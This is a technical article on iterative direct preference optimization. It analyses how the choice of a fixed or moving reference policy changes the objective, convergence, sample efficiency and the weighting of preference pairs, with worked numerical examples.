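# Choosing the reference policy in iterative preference optimization and isolating what each round changes

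## DPO, the reference policy and training in rounds

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's choices between answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DPO remains in ordinary use, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage after SFT for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters.

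DPO training keeps two models in memory, while classic RLHF keeps four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One model learns, and the loss measures its probabilities against those of a frozen model, called the reference policy, or reference for short. In a single training run, the SFT model is the obvious candidate for the reference. But many developers now train in several rounds, with new answers each time, and must choose a reference for every round. They usually choose the previous round's model, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which also points out that the objective changes whenever the reference does.

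### Policies, pairs and preferences

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The probability of a whole answer y given the prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The starting model π0 is the policy before any preference training, usually the SFT model.

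A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a better answer yw and a worse answer yl (w for winner, l for loser). To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about where the choices come from. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

p(yw beats yl | x) = σ(r(x,yw) − r(x,yl)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

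Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change none of these probabilities. Real preferences may not fit the model. For example, a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

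The remaining ingredient is a measure of how far one policy lies from another. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from πref is

KL(π‖πref) = average over answers y drawn from π of log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)],

averaged over prompts as well. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. Take a prompt with two possible answers, to which the reference gives 50% each and the policy 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.37 nats. Swap the two policies and it comes to 0.51, so the order matters. In the order that DPO inherits from RLHF, the answers come from the trained policy, and the large contributions come from answers that it gives often and the reference gives rarely.

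### From the objective to the loss

RLHF and DPO share an objective. They look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward r(x,y) over answers from π − β·KL(π‖πref).

The coefficient β sets the price of leaving the reference. For any reward function, the best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of πref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers y. To show that π* is optimal, we divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization, and collect terms to get KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*.

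So the optimal policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities, raising them for high-reward answers and lowering them for low-reward ones. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

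r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only r(x,yw) − r(x,yl). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β·log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off from two models. Replace the unknown π* with the model in training, πθ, ask for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

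L = −average over pairs of log σ( β·log[πθ(yw|x)/πref(yw|x)] − β·log[πθ(yl|x)/πref(yl|x)] ).

The quantity β·log[πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. DPO treats it as the answer's score, though no separate reward model exists.

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published groups the same terms by model. It computes the trained model's margin, which is its log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one, then subtracts the reference's margin and multiplies the result by β. The reference therefore contributes one number for each pair, its margin, and the loss falls as the trained model's margin rises relative to it.

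### What β does

The objective subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and one has a reward one point higher, which means it wins 73% of comparisons. The optimal policy's odds of producing the better answer over the other are then 2.7 to 1 with β = 1, 7.4 to 1 with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. A small β can therefore turn a moderate preference into near certainty, while a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

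A β of 0.1 is common. Rafailov and colleagues used it by default, with 0.5 for summarizing forum posts, and Meta used 0.1 for Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Notation varies between papers, so the values are not always directly comparable. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) writes η for the same coefficient. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker pull toward the reference policy.

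The RLHF literature gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since pure reward maximization would collapse onto a single top answer. It is less certain whether DPO provides this protection in practice. The DPO loss does not compute the trained policy's divergence from the reference. β acts only through log-ratios on the answers in the dataset, so a given β does not guarantee a particular distance. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that DPO and its relatives regularize weakly once the model has moved far from the reference.

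### The loop

The original recipe runs once. Two answers per prompt come from the reference, people mark the better one, and training follows. Iterative DPO repeats the cycle. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trace the name to work by Xu and colleagues in 2023. With πt for the model after round t, the next round goes like this:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from πt.
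2. Label them, using human annotators, a reward model, an answer key or a language model as judge.
3. Build pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.
4. Train on those pairs with the DPO loss. The result is πt+1.
5. Go back to the first step with πt+1.

Papers differ in how they build the preference pairs. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In every round they sampled 30 solutions per problem, checked the final answers against the key, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave them 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Yuan and colleagues instead sampled four answers per prompt, had the model grade each of its own answers out of five, and paired the highest-scoring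 answer with the lowest.

Developers train in rounds, rather than labeling one large set of pairs and training on it for longer, mainly because the pairs become outdated. Training changes what a model writes, so pairs sampled from an older model increasingly compare texts that the current one would seldom produce, and they miss its present mistakes. For Llama 3, Meta's developers ran six rounds and drew their DPO pairs mainly from the newest batches, collected with the best models of earlier rounds, so that the data would match the policy being trained more closely. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, including answers from the model being trained gave better average results after DPO than using only answers from other models. That comparison covers only the source of the answers, so it doesn't show what else a round contributes.

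### One checkpoint, several roles

Each round ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. In the next round, this checkpoint usually serves as the data generator (the model that writes the answers in the new pairs), the starting weights for training, and the reference. Sometimes it is also the judge that decides which answer is better.

Pang and colleagues used the previous round's model for the first three jobs and the answer key for judging. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model, in two rounds, to explain the internal features of other models. The SFT model generates the first set of pairs and serves as the first reference, and the round-one model does both in round two. In the theoretical setting of *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the current policy is both reference and judge, and the reward is its own log-probability of an answer.

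People use the same model to write the answers, start training and serve as the reference more for convenience than for mathematical reasons. The loss needs pairs, a model to train and a reference margin for each pair. Any frozen model that can assign a probability to the answers can supply that margin, even if it didn't write them and training didn't start from its parameters. Rafailov and colleagues proved that their formula can express any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, with any reference that gives every answer some probability. In one of their experiments, they used a public dialogue dataset whose answers came from an unknown model, so they built a separate reference by fine-tuning another model on the preferred answers.

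Several iterative recipes separate them too. Xiong and colleagues keep π0 as the reference throughout, while newer policies generate the data. This is called a fixed reference; a moving reference is one that the developer replaces during training. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) also uses the SFT model as the reference, but its online rounds start from a checkpoint already trained with DPO. In Llama 3, each round fine-tunes the pretrained model afresh before DPO, so the starting weights are not those of the models that generated the pairs.

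Chen and colleagues separate the roles of the reference and the data generator exactly for identity preference optimization, a close relative of DPO. In that method, the optimal policy is the reference multiplied by a factor that grows with each answer's average win rate against answers from the data generator. Changing the reference changes the policy being multiplied, while changing the generator changes the win rates, because each answer is compared against a different set of answers.

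*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of checkpoints for the starting weights and the reference can matter a great deal. The researchers gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran DPO in cycles, with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. The trait often grew from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle started from the previous model, but it mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Because the reference in every cycle was the checkpoint that training started from, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting weights.

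### If round three beats round two, what caused it?

Iterative training usually has this difficulty. *AIPO* (2024) suggests that rounds help because they update two things, the data generator and the reference. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, identify another possible cause, the separate preference model that iterative recipes often use to label new answers and that plain DPO lacks. In controlled experiments with models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the preference model judged newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. A one-pass method that learned from such a preference model then performed about as well as iterative DPO, with roughly 42% less training time. Some of the apparent benefit of rounds may therefore come from a more accurate preference model.

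In the mathematics experiment of Pang and colleagues, accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. To test whether the second round helped merely by adding data, they reran the first round with twice as many pairs and reached 74.8%. The extra pairs from the same model added 1.7 points, while the real second round added 4.9, and they attributed the difference to updating the model. The control makes the quantity of data an unlikely explanation for most of the second round's gain. But that round used a new data generator, new starting weights and a new reference, and the control changed none of them, so it cannot show which of the three mattered.

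Round three is even harder to interpret. The problems, the answer key and β stayed the same, but the generator, the starting weights and the reference all changed from the round-one model to the round-two model. The team also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to still collect enough wrong solutions. Accuracy rose 3.1 points, and any of those four changes could have produced the gain.

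## What a moving reference optimizes over several rounds

In theory, one can change the reference policy alone, which isn't possible in most training runs. Suppose the reward function stays the same in every round and each round reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Training never quite meets these conditions, but under them a short calculation gives the policy after any number of rounds.

### From one round to T rounds

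With the sign ∝ for "equal up to the normalizing constant", the closed form for the best policy gives, after round one,

π1 ∝ π0·exp(r/β).

A moving reference puts π1 in the place of π0 for round two:

π2 ∝ π1·exp(r/β) ∝ π0·exp(2r/β).

Every further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so after T rounds

πT ∝ π0·exp(T·r/β).

A single round from π0 with coefficient β/T has exactly this optimum. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalence in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* and call β/T the effective temperature. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β ≈ 0.033.

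With a fixed reference, every round has the same objective and so the same optimum, π1. A policy that has reached π1 exactly would not change in further rounds at the same β.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
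|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
| Round 1, either reference | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 |
| Round 2, moving reference | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 |
| Round 3, moving reference | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.92 |
| Rounds 2 and 3, fixed reference | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 |

One round at β = 1/3 produces exactly the same policy as the last round with a moving reference, so the gain from 1.35 to 1.92 does not require iteration. Moving the reference while holding β fixed therefore confounds more rounds with weaker regularization. To separate the two, an experiment needs an arm that trains for one round with β/T.

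The same algebra applies when the coefficient differs between rounds. The exponents add, so the overall coefficient β_total satisfies 1/β_total = 1/β1 + 1/β2 + … + 1/βT. To reach the policy that one round at β = 0.1 would produce, a developer can run three rounds with a moving reference and set β to 0.3 in each.

A Bayesian reading helps explain why the exponent grows. For a single round, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the reference as a prior distribution over answers and the scaled reward as the log-likelihood, which measures how well the evidence supports each answer. The optimal policy is then the posterior. With a moving reference, this posterior becomes the prior for the next round. Ordinary Bayesian updating does the same but uses only new evidence each time. Here the same reward is applied in full every round, so after three rounds it has been counted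 three times.

A moving reference also weakens the penalty's limit on total change. In one round, the optimum must score at least as well on the objective as the reference, whose penalty is zero, so its divergence from the reference is at most Δr/β, where Δr is its gain in reward. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use this bound to argue that a preference stage largely preserves a model's existing knowledge, and that the danger is training far past the optimum. Over T rounds with a moving reference, the corresponding limit on divergence from π0 is T·Δr/β, where Δr is now the gain over all the rounds.

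### β as a step size

Optimization theory has an older name for the moving-reference procedure. Gradient ascent chooses its next point by maximizing the gain that the current slope predicts, minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure of distance, and for probability distributions the usual choice is the KL divergence. (The word "descent" stays even when the goal is to maximize.) The average reward is a linear function of the answers' probabilities, so the slope predicts the gain without error. The mirror descent step is then to maximize

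average reward over answers from π − β·KL(π‖πt),

which is the DPO objective with the current policy as reference. The step size is 1/β.

So β determines where training ends when the reference is fixed, but when the reference moves, β determines how fast the policy changes and the number of rounds determines where it stops. With more rounds, the policy gets closer to one that gives only the highest-reward answers among those π0 can produce.

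*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that after T exact rounds, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most β·log(C)/T, where C is the average number of answers one must sample from π0 to see a best one. In the three-answer example, C is 5 and the bound after three rounds is 0.54, while the actual shortfall is 0.08. The bound grows only logarithmically with C, so a starting model that rarely gives the best answer needs more rounds, but not impractically many, provided each round is exact.

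Another convergence result appears in an appendix of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with an unchanging reward, that each round uses the current policy as its reference, and that each round finds the exact optimum. Their proposition is that every round of iterative DPO brings the policy closer to a target π*:

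KL(π*‖πt+1) ≤ KL(π*‖πt) − KL(πt+1‖πt).

The proof substitutes the closed form of πt+1 into the left-hand side. After rearrangement, the two sides differ only by the average reward of π* minus that of πt+1, all divided by β. If π* has the highest possible average reward, this difference can't be negative, so the inequality holds.

But Li and colleagues define π* as the policy proportional to exp(r), which does not have the highest possible average reward because it still gives some probability to bad answers. In the three-answer example, π* is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), and KL(π*‖πt) is 0.60 for the starting model and 0.05, 0.06 and 0.34 after the three rounds. The policies approach π*, pass it and move away. The proposition becomes correct if π* is instead defined as the policy that always gives the best answer. The divergences are then 1.61, 0.64, 0.22 and 0.08, and they keep falling towards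 zero. The corrected proposition agrees with the formula for πT. Both imply that iterative DPO with a moving reference converges to the unregularized optimum.

Li and colleagues prove a contraction in the strict sense, where each step shrinks the distance by at least a constant factor, for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). SPIN uses a DPO-style loss with a moving reference, but the better answer in each pair always comes from a set of expert answers and the worse one from the current model. Its exact update is πt+1 ∝ πt^(1−1/β)·π*^(1/β), where π* is now the distribution of the expert answers. For β of at least 1, KL(π*‖πt) shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/β or better in every round. The procedure has a natural stopping point because the difference between expert and model answers disappears as the model approaches π*. However, DPO commonly uses a β of 0.1, far below the required 1. The exponents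 are then −9 and 10, so the exact update overshoots and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Which policy should training reach?

Whether a moving reference leads towards a desirable policy depends on how far one trusts the reward. Xiong and colleagues keep the same objective for the whole run, average reward − β·KL(π‖π0), and use new rounds to learn the reward. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) turns their analysis into an open recipe. Each round collects comparisons where the current reward estimate is uncertain, then refits the policy to all the data so far. If the developer actively explores uncertain answers, then under the accompanying theorem the policy gets close to the optimum of this objective after a number of rounds that grows with the complexity of the problem.

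The recipe samples eight answers per prompt and uses a reward model to pick the best and the worst. It runs three iterations with 20,000 prompts each, uses the SFT model as the reference every time, and sets β to 0.1. Each round continues training from the previous round's weights, which takes half the training time of restarting from π0, with no observed loss of performance. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate was 10.2% after SFT, 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO, and 31.3% after the iterative recipe.

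The iterative arm made those large gains with a fixed reference, so a growing exponent can't explain them. The comparison doesn't isolate their cause, because that arm also had fresh answers from its own model and labels from a reward model.

The unregularized optimum is easiest to justify when the reward is reliable, as with an answer key. In the three-answer example, a fixed reference at β = 1 keeps the model so close to π0 that it gives the best answer only 53% of the time. Reward models are less reliable, so a policy that keeps moving towards the highest-scoring answers will reach some whose scores are too high.

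Another argument for moving the reference starts from cyclic preferences, where no answer is best and no reward fits the preferences. *RLHF Workflow* and the three-answer example both assume a single reward, so neither helps here. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that a policy trained to beat one fixed opponent may still lose to another. The alternative is to treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that people prefer. With cyclic preferences, the natural goal is a Nash policy, which wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy.

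Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) seeks the Nash policy by playing against itself. As Li and colleagues write the update, the previous policy πt is both the opponent and the reference, and an answer's win rate against πt takes the place of its reward:

πt+1 ∝ πt·exp(P(y beats πt)/β).

Nothing here pulls the policy back to π0, and a cycle of preferences can keep the policies from settling at the Nash policy. Consider a model that answers "rock", "paper" or "scissors" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and judges who follow the rules of the game. The Nash policy gives each answer a probability of one third. With β = 1, the exact update gives 0.473, 0.347 and 0.180, and the divergence of the Nash policy from the model rises from 0.070 to 0.075 nats. The next update increases it again. In this game, every exact update increases the divergence by the logarithm of the average of exp((P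 − 1/2)/β) over the current policy's answers, where P is an answer's win rate against that policy. Since P averages one half over those answers, the logarithm is never negative.

Convergence guarantees for such methods therefore often apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. To use that average, a developer would keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own convergence theorem covers this average, whereas in practice people evaluate the last model.

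There are two ways to make the last policy converge. One is to solve each round's game completely before moving the reference, so that the policy in training plays against itself instead of the previous round's model. The inequality that Li and colleagues stated for iterative DPO then holds with the Nash policy as π*, and each round brings the policy closer to π*. This requires an inner loop of training in every round.

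The other way is to keep a pull towards π0. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024), which people often group with SPPO, also frames training as mirror descent in a game. But its update, in the form Li and colleagues give, contains both π0 and πt. The effective reference is proportional to π0^(τ/η)·πt^(1−τ/η), where 1/η is the step size and τ is the strength of the pull. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses updates of this type and shows that the pull makes the exact step contract towards the Nash policy of the penalized game.

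With an ordinary reward, the mixed reference makes the exponent on the reward approach 1/τ instead of growing without limit. The policy therefore converges to π0·exp(r/τ), the optimum for a fixed reference with β = τ. With τ = 1 and η = 2, the three-answer example would pass through exponents of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on its way to the round-one policy in the table. INPO is thus like the method of Xiong and colleagues in where it converges, and its moving reference affects only how quickly it gets there.

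*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* speeds up the approach by basing each update on a prediction of the next opponent. It measures progress by the duality gap, which is how much an ideal opponent could still gain. Its bound on this gap after T rounds falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for INPO, so halving the bound takes twice as many rounds instead of four times as many.

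The game-theoretic argument supports updating the opponent more directly than it supports updating the reference. A policy's predictability shows up only when it faces new opponents. Moving the reference along with the opponent keeps each round's change to the policy small, but a method can also update the opponent while keeping π0 as the reference in every round.

### Many mild rounds or one strong round

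Even if T rounds at β and one round at β/T have the same optimum, they differ in how hard it is to reach with a limited number of samples. The single round appears to need less compute.

Shu and colleagues study this for training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Their method, BOLT, samples answers from the reference, weights each in proportion to exp(r/β), and fine-tunes the model on the weighted answers. Repeating these steps with the newest model as the reference produces the moving-reference sequence.

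Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and a correct answer earns one point. Seven exact rounds at β = 1 raise the success rate to 92%, and so does one exact round at β = 1/7. But the single round gives each correct answer about 1,100 times the weight of an incorrect one, so the result depends almost entirely on the few correct samples. By the formula that Shu and colleagues use, 1,000 samples in that round have an effective sample size of about 12, compared with at least 780 in each of the seven milder rounds. Even with 7,000 samples, as many as the seven rounds use in total, the single round would have an effective sample size of only about 83.

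The mild rounds also make finding a correct answer more likely. On the same problem, with four rounds of eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 28% if all 32 attempts come from the starting model. If each round instead samples from the exactly updated policy, the success rate per attempt rises from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9% and 17%, and the chance of at least one correct answer is 90%. Shu and colleagues prove that refreshing the sampler never lowers this chance, given the same total number of attempts and a reward that separates good answers from bad.

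Part of that advantage comes from refreshing the data generator. If the generator is refreshed but π0 remains the reference, the success rate rises to 2.7% after the first round and stays there. This raises the chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts from 28% to 52%, and moving the reference as well raises it to 90%. A lower β with the fixed reference would close some of this gap, but it would also give rare answers larger weights.

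This calculation ignores the chance that a round samples no correct answer to a problem. With eight attempts at a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time in the first round, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. The success rate on that problem can then rise only if what the model learns on other problems carries over. If the starting model never gives a correct answer, no number of exact rounds will change that. Shu and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not record how often the sampled answers to each prompt contained a correct one, so their experiments offer limited help on this point.

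Huang and colleagues find that mild rounds also help the optimization itself. They construct a problem on which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. On this problem they analyse REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that follows the gradient of the average reward, using exact gradients. Early in training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best answer collapses, because probability moves first to answers that are better than average but not the best. The gradient depends on what the policy currently produces, so the best answer almost stops contributing to it. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

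A penalty towards π0 does not prevent the collapse, because β must shrink in proportion to ε to permit a policy within ε of the maximum, and the penalty then becomes too weak. With a moving reference, β can stay large because the final policy no longer has to lie near π0. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed then grows only as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, for a simplified version of PPO that repeatedly resets the reference.

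They add that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse, because it shares its optimum with the fixed-reference objective. This is a reasonable conjecture for DPO, but the proof covers only REINFORCE, which raises the average reward directly and does not fit a loss on pairs of answers. Two methods with the same optimum can reach it through different updates. The positive results also rely on a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features.

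### Where real training departs from the formula

The exact formula assumes that every round reaches its optimum. DPO runs typically take a pass or two through the data at a low learning rate, and they may stop well short of it. Suppose that each round starts from the last round's weights and covers half the remaining distance to its optimum, measured in the exponent on the reward. With β = 1, the exponents after rounds one, two and three are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 with a fixed reference, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with a moving one. In the three-answer example, the probability of the best answer after round three is 49% with the fixed reference and 69% with the moving one, compared with 53% and 93% under exact optimization. A fixed-reference run can therefore keep improving for several rounds just by getting closer to the same optimum. A short experiment may find only a modest difference between the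 two references.

Labels can push training the other way, past any optimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a one-point reward lead should still lose 27% of its comparisons, and DPO infers the size of the lead from how often the answer loses. If the labels come from an answer key, or from a reward model that always picks its higher-scoring answer, the preferred answer never loses, and only an infinite reward gap fits a 100% win rate. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, and the learning rate and number of steps determine where the policy stops. Neither T nor β/T describes such a run accurately. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues more generally that DPO matches the RLHF objective only under an implicit assumption, which can fail.

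Rewards may also change between rounds. If round t uses the reward rt, then exact rounds with a moving reference give

πT ∝ π0·exp((r1 + r2 + … + rT)/β).

With a moving reference, the final policy reflects the sum of the judges' rewards from every round. This can be useful because independent errors in the judges partly cancel in the sum, while whatever the judges agree on accumulates. With a fixed reference, the exact optimum depends only on the reward in the current round's data, so older judgments matter only if the developer keeps the older pairs.

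Errors in fitting the policy add up in the same way as rewards, because each round takes the previous model as its reference, mistakes included, and multiplies its probabilities again. For Huang and colleagues' guarantee to hold, each round's divergence from the exact optimum must stay below a limit that shrinks slightly faster than 1/T² as the number of rounds T grows. In the three-answer example, the limit is about 0.00017 nats per round for a run of three rounds and about 0.00001 for a run of ten. These are sufficient conditions, and training may well succeed with larger errors. Shu and colleagues instead bound the average shortfall over all the rounds. Their bound includes the average fitting error per round, so a longer run doesn't reduce the contribution of errors that recur in every round.

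A consistent bias in the judge is hard to remove, because fresh samples and careful optimization only reproduce it. If two equally good answers are equally likely under π0 and the judge gives the longer one an extra 0.2 points, one exact round at β = 0.1 makes the longer answer 7.4 times as likely as the shorter one. The ratio stays at 7.4 in later rounds if the reference is fixed, but reaches about 400 after round three if the reference moves.

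## How the reference weights each training pair within a round

When a round stops before reaching its exact optimum, what the model has learned depends on how strongly each pair affects the updates to its parameters. The reference policy sets that strength for each pair.

### The weight in the gradient

Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write mθ for the trained model's margin on a pair and mref for the reference's. The loss on the pair is −log σ(β·(mθ − mref)). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference is frozen, so only mθ changes with the parameters:

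gradient of the loss = −average over pairs of β·w·∇mθ, where w = σ(−β·(mθ − mref)).

Here ∇mθ is the direction in parameter space that widens the policy's margin fastest, and it doesn't depend on the reference. The reference enters only through w, a weight between 0 and 1, so it can strengthen or weaken a pair's effect on the update but never reverse it.

The weight depends on the relative margin, mθ − mref. With β = 0.1, a pair has weight 0.5 when the two margins are equal, 0.27 when the policy's margin is 10 nats above the reference's, 0.05 when it is 30 nats above, and 0.73 when it is 10 nats below. Rafailov and colleagues say the weight measures how wrongly the implicit reward orders the two answers. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, call the reference a "data weight adjuster".

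### Starting a round from zero

If round two starts from the round-one model and also uses it as the reference, the two margins are equal on every pair at first, so the loss starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and every weight starts at 0.5.

Developers can trigger this reset unintentionally. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) traces the code path of its own experiments through LLaMA-Factory and TRL, two open-source training tools. If the configuration doesn't specify a reference, the software uses a frozen copy of the policy from the start of DPO. Starting a new run from the latest checkpoint therefore changes the reference to that checkpoint unless the developer explicitly sets it to π0.

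If π0 stays the reference, round two opens with unequal weights, because its starting weights already contain what round one taught. Take four pairs and β = 0.1:

| Change in the pair's margin during round one | Weight with π0 as reference | Share of total weight | Weight after a reset | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 nats | 0.73 | 45% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 31% | 0.50 | 25% |
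| +10 nats | 0.27 | 17% | 0.50 | 25% |
| +20 nats | 0.12 | 7% | 0.50 | 25% |

Resetting the reference raises the average weight from 0.40 to 0.50, which acts like a higher learning rate even if both arms of a comparison use the same one. It also shifts weight from pairs the model has gotten worse on to pairs it has already learned.

Changes of 10 nats are realistic. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides existing preference data into chunks and trains on them in turn, with a moving reference. In the paper's measurements on the UltraFeedback dataset, a 10.7-billion-parameter model had an average margin of −38.6 nats after SFT and −25.1 after DPO on a different dataset. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin rose by the average 13.5 nats would start the next step with weight 0.21 under the old reference and 0.5 under the new one.

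The effect is smaller when β is smaller. At β = 0.01, a 10-nat gain lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.48, and a 100-nat gain lowers it to 0.27. Gains close to 100 nats occur on pairs the model has trained on. In Kim and colleagues' work, the average margin on UltraFeedback was 84.4 nats after the step that trained on it.

The reference can also be a model trained further than the starting weights. Pan and colleagues first train a model on the preference data, then restart from the SFT model with the trained model as reference. With β = 0.1, a pair starts at weight 0.73 if this reference favours the chosen response by 10 nats more than the SFT model does, while a pair that the earlier run failed to learn starts near 0.5 or below. Training therefore starts with more weight on the pairs that the earlier run learned. Tuning mostly selected a larger β than in ordinary DPO, for example 0.2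 instead of 0.005 for the Qwen2.5 7B base model. A plausible reason is that ordinary DPO needs a small β to move far from its reference, whereas here the reference already lies in the direction of training.

### A new reference at every step

A developer can reset the reference more often than once a round. In the limit, the current policy replaces it after every optimizer step. The two margins are then equal each time the software computes a gradient, so every weight is always 0.5 and the gradient becomes

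−(β/2)·average over pairs of ∇mθ.

The reference no longer affects training, which only raises the average margin. Widening a margin from 50 to 51 nats counts as much as widening one from −1 to 0.

When labels are noisy, a fixed reference limits how far training widens the margin between two answers. Suppose one answer wins 73% of comparisons against another, so that both orders appear in the data. The net push towards the usual winner is β·(0.73 − σ(β·d)), where d is the relative margin in that answer's favour. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the push reaches zero at d = 10 nats, which is the optimum of the DPO objective. If the reference is replaced at every step, d is zero whenever the gradient is computed, so the push stays at 0.23β and the policy's margin between the answers keeps growing for as long as training lasts. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate when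 the loss lacks the weighting.

The effect of β on step size also depends on how long each round runs. In mirror descent, where every round reaches its optimum, a larger β means a smaller step. When a round lasts only one gradient step, β multiplies the gradient, so a larger β means a larger step under plain gradient descent.

Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, and Adam removes even this effect. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Doubling β doubles both quantities, so their ratio stays the same. With a new reference at every step, β therefore has almost no effect. It still matters slightly because of a small constant in Adam's denominator and any cap on the gradient's size, which a larger β triggers more often. It matters more if the loss has another term, such as the one Pang and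 colleagues added to raise the probability of correct solutions, because β then sets the balance between the two terms.

Adam also cancels part of an ordinary reset's effect on step size. If every pair in a round started with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, Adam's steps would be nearly the same size. Adam cannot cancel differences in weight between pairs, because those change the gradient's direction. It also adjusts with a delay. When the reference changes mid-run and the weights jump back to 0.5, Adam's running averages still reflect the earlier, smaller gradients, so its steps are too large for a while.

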